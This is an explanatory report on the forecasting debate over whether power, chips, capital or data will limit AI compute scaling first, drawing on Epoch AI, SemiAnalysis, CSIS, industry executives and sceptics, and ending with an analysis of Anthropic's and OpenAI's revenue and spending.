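# What forecasters disagree about when they ask which constraint will limit AI scaling first

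## What it means for one constraint to bind first

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT depend on very large amounts of computation, or compute. Developers use compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers on a body of data until it does its tasks well, and then to run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Both happen on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, of which Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Accelerators cost money and must be installed at a site with cooling and a large supply of electricity. Training a model also requires data, such as text, code and images.

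The resources behind AI have grown very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks them, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a popular chip in 2023 and 2024, and analysts use the unit to add up chips of different makes. Epoch AI also expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Lenders, chip factories and power companies cannot all expand at the same speed, so sooner or later one of them will hold the others back. Forecasters disagree about which, partly because they interpret the question differently.

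### Scarce, slow, expensive and binding

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the current growth rate, so more of it alone would allow more AI compute. An input can be essential without binding. An accelerator, for example, needs a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), a stack of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and advanced packaging that joins the two. A March 2026 item by Venkat Somala in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. If that is right, extra logic dies would have produced no extra accelerators that year.

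An input can also be expensive without binding. When Anthropic wanted more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for them. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest portion carried 5.75% interest and was partly guaranteed by the chip designer Broadcom, while a $4.5 billion portion without that guarantee carried 8.5%. Anthropic got the money despite these high rates, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. Data-centre sites that already have permits and a large power connection are harder to get than financing. To get 1.43 GW of critical IT load (the power for the computers, excluding cooling), Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack used five separate projects, which let them build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to develop every site.

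An input is short when offering more for it only moves the same quantity from one buyer to another. If a higher offer brings out more of the input within the year, the input is merely expensive. A high price alone is therefore little help in telling whether an input is short.

A long build time becomes a binding constraint when orders go in too late, so whether it binds depends partly on how well people foresaw demand. The most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, according to Epoch AI's August 2024 report on the limits to AI scaling. A company that needs such a plant in 2030 and ordered it in 2025 is not delayed by the build time.

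Some scarce inputs also have substitutes. If a local grid cannot supply 5 GW to one campus, a developer can generate its own power on site, or might spread a training run over data centres in several regions. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, though these may have been close together. Generating on site requires turbines or some other plant, and spreading out a run requires very fast links between the sites. The original shortage stops binding only if enough of the substitute is available in time.

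### One formula

For a given year, the relation between money, chips and power fits on one line:

New compute per year ≤ the smallest of (B ÷ c), (N × f) and (P × e)

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that chips can perform each second, measured in FLOP/s. B is the year's budget for new AI capacity, and c is the cost of one FLOP/s, including everything a working installation needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings, so dividing B by the price of bare chips overestimates how much compute the budget can buy.

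N is the number of accelerators that manufacturers make in the year, and f is the FLOP/s of each. For the H100, f is 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its reference. This is the peak speed on the specification sheet, and chips in real use run slower.

P is the new electrical power that becomes available to AI data centres, in watts, and e is the FLOP/s that each watt supports. The value of e depends on which equipment the power figure covers. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts by itself. With its share of the server and network equipment, the figure is about 1,450 watts in Epoch AI's model, and with cooling and power distribution as well, it is 1,700 watts in Epoch AI's 2024 report. So e is about 2.8 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the chip and 1.2 trillion for the whole facility, and multiplying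 a facility's power by the chip's efficiency overstates its compute by a factor of 2.4. OpenAI has said that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, without making clear whether that meant the power of the computing equipment or of whole facilities. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely meant the computing equipment, which gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, the estimate drops to just over 1 million.

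The formula includes "at most" because chips can sit idle after they have been paid for and delivered. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue, though by late that year the gap had shrunk to weeks.

The three terms also affect one another. A chip shortage raises chip prices, which raises c and shrinks the first term, so the shortage can look like a lack of money in the accounts. A better chip design raises f and usually e too, at a pace forecasters dispute. This year's budget also helps determine how many factories exist in three years. The formula works well enough for a single year, provided that whoever uses it checks why c is high.

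Data has no term of its own because a shortage of it limits how much compute a developer can usefully spend on training, not how many chips anyone can buy or power. Developers also use much of their compute for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, and that in 2024 experiments took more of the research share than final training runs did. A data shortage could still reduce the supply of compute indirectly. If bigger training runs stopped producing better models, customers might pay less than expected and investors might cut B.

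To illustrate the formula with invented round numbers, suppose an industry builds one type of chip, which performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One unit of new compute is 10²¹ FLOP/s, or one million of these chips.

| Input | Invented values | New compute it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $300 billion, at $30 per trillion FLOP/s | 10 units |
| Chips | 8 million chips, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | 8 units |
| Power | 6 GW, at 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at the facility | 6 units |

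The industry adds 6 units, and power is the binding constraint. Another $100 billion would not raise that number, and neither would another chip factory, since two million finished chips already have no power to run on. One more gigawatt would add a full unit, but three more would add only two, because the chips run out at 8 units. Relieving one shortage helps only until the next one binds, so a forecaster who is right about power in this industry may have to start talking about chips a year later.

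### How to find a crux

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. People who argue about AI scaling disagree about dozens of quantities, but most of those disagreements are not cruxes. A disagreement about one variable is a crux if switching from one side's value to the other's, with everything else held fixed, changes which constraint binds first.

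In the invented industry, if one side expects 6 GW of new power and the other expects 7, power binds either way. The extra gigawatt considerably affects how much compute gets built, but not what runs short first. If the second side expected 10 GW instead, chips would bind, and the power forecast would be a crux. Similarly, whether the budget will be $300 billion or $600 billion doesn't change which constraint binds first. Whether it will be $300 billion or $150 billion is a crux, because $150 billion buys only 5 units and money would then bind.

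The test's one weakness is that its result can depend on whose forecast it starts from. Suppose a pessimist accepts the table, while an optimist agrees about money but expects enough chips for 12 units and enough power for 11. The pessimist thinks power binds first, and the optimist thinks money does. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's figure for chips, power still limits the build-out to 6 units. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's figure for chips, the binding constraint changes from money to chips. Chip production is therefore a crux only for the optimist, so it is safer to run the test from both forecasts before dismissing a variable.

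### Which compute, where, and by when

Even a careful test goes wrong if the two sides have different questions in mind, and three ambiguities cause most of the trouble.

The most common difference is between forecasts for a single training run and forecasts for all AI compute. In a 2024 report that is still a usual reference point, Epoch AI examined how large one training run could be by 2030, and expected power to bind first and chips second. It guessed that the best-supplied company might hold a third of the power in American AI data centres and put 80% of that into one run, or about a quarter of the total. A single run can keep growing for a while even when the total does not, if its owner takes a larger share or concentrates it in fewer places. Companies do seem to be concentrating compute in fewer sites. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power in one AI data centre has doubled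 every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year.

Leading developers have had room to grow in this way because they use a minority of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20 to 30% of it at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the industry knows how long chips wait between sale and use. If the wait is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that date; if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. The three companies had fewer than 4 million. Epoch AI's newer medians, published in September 2026, add up to 3.5 million, which gives 22% or 30% depending on the wait. The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but they share much of their evidence, and the figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

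Which constraint binds first can also depend on whether the question is about the United States or the world. Accelerators can be shipped anywhere, but a grid connection in Virginia can be used only there. A shortage of chips would therefore slow every country's build-out, while a shortage of American power might send the chips abroad, so that power would bind for the United States but not for the world. How much the two answers can differ depends on how much of the industry is American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of more than 500 systems, found about 75% of computing performance in the United States and 15% in China, though its data covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity.

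The date matters just as much. A large new power station can't be ready by 2027 if the decision to build it is made today, but Epoch AI thought that gas or solar plants could follow within three to five years of a decision, so they could be running by 2030. Money may instead become a tighter constraint over time, and a person can consistently believe that it is no obstacle in 2027 but the main one in 2030. Lenders are willing now. But if the leading developers came to use most of the world's compute and still wanted four times as much each year, Epoch AI calculates that the industry's capital expenditure would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling three times would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030.

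Two forecasters can seem to contradict each other because they are talking about different sets of chips. Suppose Ruth says that compute will keep quadrupling every year and that chip production is not limiting it, while Omar says that compute grows about 2.5 times a year and that chip production is the limit. Ruth is thinking of the leading developers, and OpenAI's growth is consistent with her figure, since its computing power grew roughly fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Omar is thinking of every AI chip sold in the world. His figure comes from Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

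Both can be right as long as the leading developers keep taking a larger share. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 25% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold. (The total grows at nearly the same rate as the yearly additions once the additions have grown steadily for a few years.) Their share would be 40% at the end of 2026, 64% at the end of 2027 and an impossible 102% at the end of 2028.

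The date is sensitive to Omar's number. In a similar illustration from May 2026, Epoch AI assumed that the two largest developers started at 20% and that the world's compute tripled each year. They would need nearly five years to reach 80%. If the world's compute grew 2.5 times a year instead, they would need about three. Either way, Ruth and Omar have no reason to disagree about 2027. Ruth's position on 2030 depends on the world's supply of compute growing much faster than it does now, and Omar has to explain why it won't.

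## What Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis, executives and sceptics expect

The published forecasts differ in scope, much as Ruth's and Omar's do. They also date from different points between 2024 and 2026, when the shortages were changing. Many of the people quoted sell something whose price depends on which constraint will limit scaling first.

### Four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run at the time had used roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Six more years of fourfold growth would multiply that by about 4,000 and give 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch AI then estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow on its own. (A token, in the table, is a fragment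 of text or its equivalent in images.)

| Input | What the largest run could get by 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
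| Latency | A minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or 6 GW.

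Supply only just covered this. Epoch AI expected American data centre capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. That would leave 30 GW for AI, and the best-supplied company could put about 8 GW into one run. Because AI gets only what is left over, the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 20% a year, AI would get about 59 GW. At 10%, it would get about 11 GW, and the largest run would have 3 GW, half of what it needs.

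Chips left more room, since the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's median forecast was that 100 million could be available for it. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year, limited by how fast manufacturers could expand packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It did not expect a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, because the two million H100s forecast for 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant production lines' capacity. Its estimate for data had the widest range, because nobody knew how much images and video could add to text.

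Latency is the least familiar of the four constraints. A model learns from data in batches. Chips can process millions of tokens in a batch at once, but they have to update the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Within each batch, the computation has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Each layer takes a minimum time however many chips are used, because the chips need time to start each calculation and exchange results. Larger batches help, but increasing them beyond a critical size adds little.

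In one of Epoch AI's examples, each layer takes at least 120 microseconds, a batch holds 60 million tokens, and training lasts nine months. The largest model that can be trained in that time has 700 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would learn from 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough to pass through roughly 850 layers. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers reduce the maximum size of the run, while batches that grow with the model increase it. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's final range is 15 times the run it thought feasible, so latency would limit only much larger runs.

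Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, but left open whether anyone would pay for them. It ranked power ahead of chips as a constraint because it assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, given that new transmission lines took about ten years and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. But Epoch AI acknowledged that power "may be more malleable" than chip production. It calculated that building gas plants for the chips would add only about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, or 40% by 2030, and noted that the United States had added 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Someone who expects developers to build their own power on a large scale can accept most of these numbers and still expect chips to become a constraint before power.

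### Epoch AI's later views

Epoch AI no longer ranked the constraints in *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It now considered investment and inference as well as training, and saw "no single compelling argument" against current trends continuing to 2030. If they did, the leading models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI thought the most credible causes of a slowdown were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

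Epoch AI's forecast depends on leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. It expected the compute in the largest training runs to grow fourfold to fivefold a year, but the installed stock of leading AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold. It reconciled the two by pointing out that one run used only about 2.5% of the stock. After five years of 2.3-fold growth, the stock would be 64 times larger, and a run 1,000 times larger would need about 39% of it, unless runs also became longer or chips were used more efficiently. The stock has so far grown faster than expected, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025.

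Much of Epoch AI's argument since then has appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose essays give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts the first Colossus data centre, which xAI completed in 122 days, with Meta's much larger Hyperion, which was due to take four or five years. If each larger site takes longer to build, the growth of the largest clusters slows even when money and chips are plentiful.

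In May 2026, Josh You turned from individual sites to the industry's total output, which becomes the limit in Ruth's forecast during 2028. He did not expect a sudden stop when the leading developers reach that limit, because even flat spending would add chips for years. Later that month, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Campbell Hutcheson's August essay for Epoch AI did not count financing as a near-term limit. These essays treat the total supply of compute as the main concern, but they do not settle whether chips or power will limit it.

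### Why SemiAnalysis expects chips to bind

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, names silicon as the main constraint. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* on 12 March that the industry had been through shortages of packaging and data-centre power and was "now firmly in the silicon shortage phase". The shortage was of memory and N3, the family of 3-nanometre processes at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that most new accelerators use. TSMC has to build more factory space before it can install more machines, and they did not expect it to meet demand for two years. They estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, whereas Epoch AI had assumed in 2024 that AI would take about 20% of the most advanced wafers. They still listed data centres and power among the major constraints.

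Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, explained the order in an interview the same month, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said that a data centre takes less than a year to build, while a chip factory takes two to three years. Chips still did not run short first, because manufacturers could shift capacity from phones and personal computers to AI. Suppliers of packaging and power had no such reserve and had to expand from a small base. By 2026, Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, and Patel thought there was no more capacity to shift, so further growth needed new factories.

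Patel expects the shortage to reach EUV tools by 2028 or 2029. These lithography machines print the finest layers of advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, with a supply chain that includes thousands of specialised firms. Patel also blames caution among suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a certain number of chips, Nvidia prepares to make somewhat fewer, and its suppliers prepare for fewer still. Part of the shortage would therefore come from suppliers who doubted the demand until it was too late to meet it.

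Patel's forecast that EUV tools will limit AI scaling by 2030 depends on AI revenue as much as on lithography. On his figures, the tools in use by then could supply chips for about 200 GW of data centres a year if they made only AI chips, and each gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Using all that capacity would cost $10 trillion a year, about ten times what the industry is spending in 2026. If half the tools made chips for phones and computers instead, the cost would still be $5 trillion a year.

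Patel expects buyers to get around the power shortage by paying more. He estimates that owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour, and that doubling the price of electricity would raise this to only about $1.50. Developers can therefore afford inefficient generators, and he expects about half of new capacity by the end of the decade to run on power generated on site. But he also said that construction delays were keeping some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised, and he named Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies with delays. Construction was evidently delaying some compute even in the month when SemiAnalysis announced a silicon shortage.

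Patel has a commercial interest in shortages, because SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of them. When his interviewer asked how much capacity Google would have by the end of 2027, he replied, "Buy my data." But the firm benefits from shortages of any kind, so it has no clear reason to name chips rather than power as the limiting constraint.

### The case for electricity

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, took the opposite view in 2025. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and treats even access to advanced chips as secondary. CSIS claimed that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already had. If so, power was the binding constraint, but outsiders can't easily check the claim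 because companies don't publish how many chips they have waiting for power.

The argument starts from the grid's lack of spare capacity. America has added 172 GW of nominal generating capacity since 2010, but much of it is wind and solar, which grid operators can't fully count on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, credits coal plants with 84% of their capacity at such times, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. CSIS made similar adjustments for the whole country and found that dependable capacity had stagnated and might have fallen. It concluded that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. Yet data centres in Northern Virginia were waiting up to seven years for power, and a gas plant whose developer ordered turbines in 2025 was unlikely to open before 2030.

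Patel thinks the same grid has about 200 GW to spare. Utilities build for the hottest days of the year, so roughly a fifth of the system sits idle most of the time. He argues that data centres could use this capacity if there were enough batteries or backup plants to cover the few peaks, though he admits that the regulation would be difficult. Both he and CSIS are right, because CSIS is describing the peak and he is describing the rest of the year. They disagree mainly about how soon regulators will let data centres use this idle capacity, and who will supply the batteries.

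One of CSIS's own examples supports Patel. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it could still get electricity by renting mobile gas generators, which cost far more to run per unit generated.

CSIS sells neither chips nor power, but its paper ends by proposing federal electricity policies, which a shortage helps to justify. Its forecast that more than 80 GW of data-centre capacity could open by 2030 comes from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also used SemiAnalysis's data-centre figures in its 2024 report and thanked Patel for his help. Agreement among the three on data-centre capacity is therefore weaker evidence than if each had counted separately.

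Executives' views on power often fit what their companies sell. The head of NextEra, America's largest utility company, said in 2024 that sites for 1 GW data centres existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. He also thought gas pipelines might be an obstacle and renewable energy might be more feasible. NextEra is a major owner of wind and solar farms. Elon Musk is much more pessimistic about power on Earth. According to Patel's interviewer, he argues that orders for one crucial turbine blade stretch beyond 2030 and that permits for hundreds of gigawatts will be impossible to get. He proposes putting data centres in orbit, and he owns the rocket company that would launch them. Patel replies that a shortage of chips would limit data centres in space just as much.

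Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. This is a goal rather than a forecast, but OpenAI benefits if suppliers believe it and expand.

### The case for capital

In 2026 The Information published "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck" as partner content, separate from its newsroom's reporting. The article drew on a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which borrow heavily to rent out GPUs. Its argument is mainly about how much data centres will cost. McKinsey projected that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, and the article put the total cost near $7 trillion, at up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

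The executives were less sure. Charles Fisher, Lambda's chief financial officer, said that financing could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers want computing power sooner than companies can build data centres. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that lenders would always finance a project with a contract from a customer with a strong credit rating. Nebius, for instance, could borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius didn't sell. All three companies have an interest in persuading lenders that such projects are safe. Even so, they describe a shortage of money for companies without rich customers, which could exist even if the industry as a whole had plenty.

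A lack of money can briefly constrain even the largest developers. Patel says that for about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and changed their minds once it had raised the money. Anthropic limited its orders because it feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Revenue instead grew faster, leaving it short of compute, and by the time the money arrived, much of the capacity had already been sold.

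### What the sceptics doubt

Some sceptics doubt that AI will earn enough to pay for the build-out. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against overpriced assets, argues that a GPU loses its value within three years. A common estimate is six, so if Burry is right, each chip costs its owner at least twice as much per year as that estimate implies. Rental prices in early 2026 suggested that GPUs hold their value for longer than Burry claims. Patel reports that some AI developers had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour, on contracts of two to three years, for H100s that were already about two years old. But he also says that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 would be worth only about $0.70 an hour by 2027. The high price of old chips therefore partly reflects the shortage, and Burry could prove right soon after it ends.

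Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold growth in demand for AI doesn't settle this doubt, because it counts tokens, not dollars, and a token from a small model costs far less than one from a large model. Emberson and Sevilla also estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could serve between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of requests, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show whether demand had already exceeded supply.

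Amory Lovins, a physicist who co-founded the energy-efficiency institute RMI, doubts the electricity forecasts. They can be too high if developers announce more sites than they build, or if chips and software become more efficient than expected. The 80 GW that CSIS cites includes projects at various stages of development, and some may never open. If Lovins is right, power is less likely to limit scaling. Patel also thinks power is less likely to be the limit, but he expects enormous demand and thinks suppliers will meet it.

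Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Toby Ord question how much AI will keep improving with scale. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, has long argued that neural networks won't become reliable reasoners just by getting larger. LeCun, a computer scientist who left Meta to found a company with a different approach to AI, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, stresses how much extra compute each further improvement takes. Their arguments matter for funding rather than chip supply, because investors will pay for ever larger clusters only while the resulting models keep getting more valuable. Epoch AI replies that once scaling begins to improve performance on a task, more scaling usually improves it further, but it concedes that nobody knows which of today's weaknesses scaling will remove.

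The forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, written when Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were new, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. The amount of scaling that took about six years in the 2020s would then take 20 to 25 years, with no new supply of natural text to help.

The table lists forecasters' positions by the constraint they expect to limit AI scaling first. For sceptics who do not name one, it gives the constraint their argument implies.

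| Who | Date | First constraint | Scope | Variable on which the view rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, report on scaling | August 2024 | Power, then chips | Largest single training run, mainly in the US, by 2030 | Growth of power for data centres |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2025 | None ranked first | Leading models and AI as a whole, to 2030 | Continued investment |
| Epoch AI, Josh You's essay | May 2026 | Total supply of compute | Leading developers, late 2020s | Growth of world compute and spending |
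| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | Advanced logic chips and memory | World, 2026 to 2028 | Factory space for N3 and memory |
| Patel | March 2026 | Chips, then EUV tools by 2028 or 2029 | World, to 2030 | Output of EUV tools, and revenue |
| CSIS | 2025 | Electricity | US, near term | Waiting time for dependable power |
| Musk, as his interviewer recounts | By March 2026 | Power and permits | Data centres on Earth | Turbine deliveries and permits |
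| The Information, partner content | 2026 | Capital | Companies that rent out GPUs | Lenders' trust in customers and chips |
| Burry | By March 2026 | Money (implied) | Owners of GPUs | Useful life of a chip |
| Lovins | 2025 | None named, but not power | US electricity demand | Efficiency and cancelled projects |
| Marcus, LeCun and Ord | To 2026 | Money (implied) | Large AI models | Gains from further scaling |
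| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | None in particular | Largest training runs after 2027 to 2029 | Growth of training compute, and natural text |

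## Whether AI revenue will grow fast enough to pay for the build-out

Burry, Marcus, LeCun and Ord all raise doubts that affect B, the year's budget for new AI capacity. AI developers and cloud companies fund part of that budget from their earnings. The rest comes from lenders and shareholders, who expect those earnings to grow. Weak revenue would leave the companies with less cash to spend and make lenders and shareholders less willing to provide the rest.

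### Which revenue?

Booked revenue is what a company earned in a given period. Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run-rate is far above its booked annual revenue. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it booked $4.59 billion that year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), an article on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. The run-rate was the better guide to what Anthropic could afford in 2026, provided its customers kept buying.

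OpenAI's revenue run-rate is partly a forecast. The company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report also published by Hindustan Times. Actual revenue could be lower if subscribers cancel or usage drops.

Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for sales through cloud platforms. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, explain that Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, whereas OpenAI books only the share it receives from the cloud provider. For example, if a platform sold $100 of tokens and kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. The choice can greatly affect reported revenue. In late September 2026 a figure of $70 billion circulated for OpenAI's run-rate, but later reports put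 it near $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a market commentary hostile to OpenAI, attributes the gap to partners' gross revenue.

Another problem is that adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' counts some of it twice. When a customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic passes much of the money on to cloud companies such as Google and Amazon for computing, and they book it as revenue too. The research firm Exponential View tried to remove this double counting, and You and Bye cite its estimate that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run-rate of about $175 billion in June 2026.

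The table gives the latest figures for the two largest developers. Anthropic's booked revenue comes from its filing with the US securities regulator, where false statements carry legal penalties. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports the third-quarter figures. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures reach the press through unnamed sources, including the one for The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

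| Company | Period | Revenue | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | $65 billion | Run-rate | Press report |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Booked | Unnamed source, after a call with investors |
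| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Run-rate | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Run-rate | Unnamed sources |

You and Bye add the two companies' revenue run-rates together, so that a customer who switches between them doesn't count as growth. The combined run-rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue rarely double it in a year. But You and Bye suspect part of the 2026 jump came from coding agents becoming useful enough to sell widely, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect, with OpenAI's run-rate growing more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024.

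Growth has slowed since August. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 47% from the second to the third. It may have slowed further within the third quarter. Revenue for that quarter corresponds to $68 billion a year, compared with the $65 billion a year reported for the end of July. Depending on which weeks the July figure covers, this suggests growth of 4% to 9% a month, which would multiply revenue by 1.7 to 2.8 over a year. The inference is weak because the July figure comes from a press report and the two figures may measure revenue differently. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, but according to the Hindustan Times article, its run-rate then stayed flat through October and November and ended up nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The article's sources mainly blame the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2.

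### The argument that money binds first

Someone who expects money to limit AI scaling first has to believe that spending on compute is growing faster than the cash AI companies generate from their operations, that outside investors must cover the difference, and that those investors will stop funding it when growth slows.

In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz projected in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is what remains of customers' payments after running costs and before investment. Beyond that point, the five companies together would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Their capital expenditure was $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 11% more than in the previous quarter, and Epoch AI's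 *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

Anthropic fits much less well. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose 329% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to about $18.8 billion. Its revenue rose from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion over the same period, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Compute therefore cost Anthropic about 57 cents for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.75 a year earlier.

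In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, more than in the whole first half of the year, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic told investors that a main cause was $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than multi-year contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). A company that pays extra to get compute immediately is short of compute rather than customers, even if its losses make it look short of money.

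Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this was mostly an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that holders could convert into shares. Changes in the value of these notes and related contracts count as losses, though Anthropic pays no cash when they occur.

OpenAI comes closer to fitting the argument. It lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so its costs were about $21 billion. But revenue had risen about 50% since the second quarter, while costs had risen about 24%. At those rates, revenue would have covered costs within a year, though two flat months make that much less likely.

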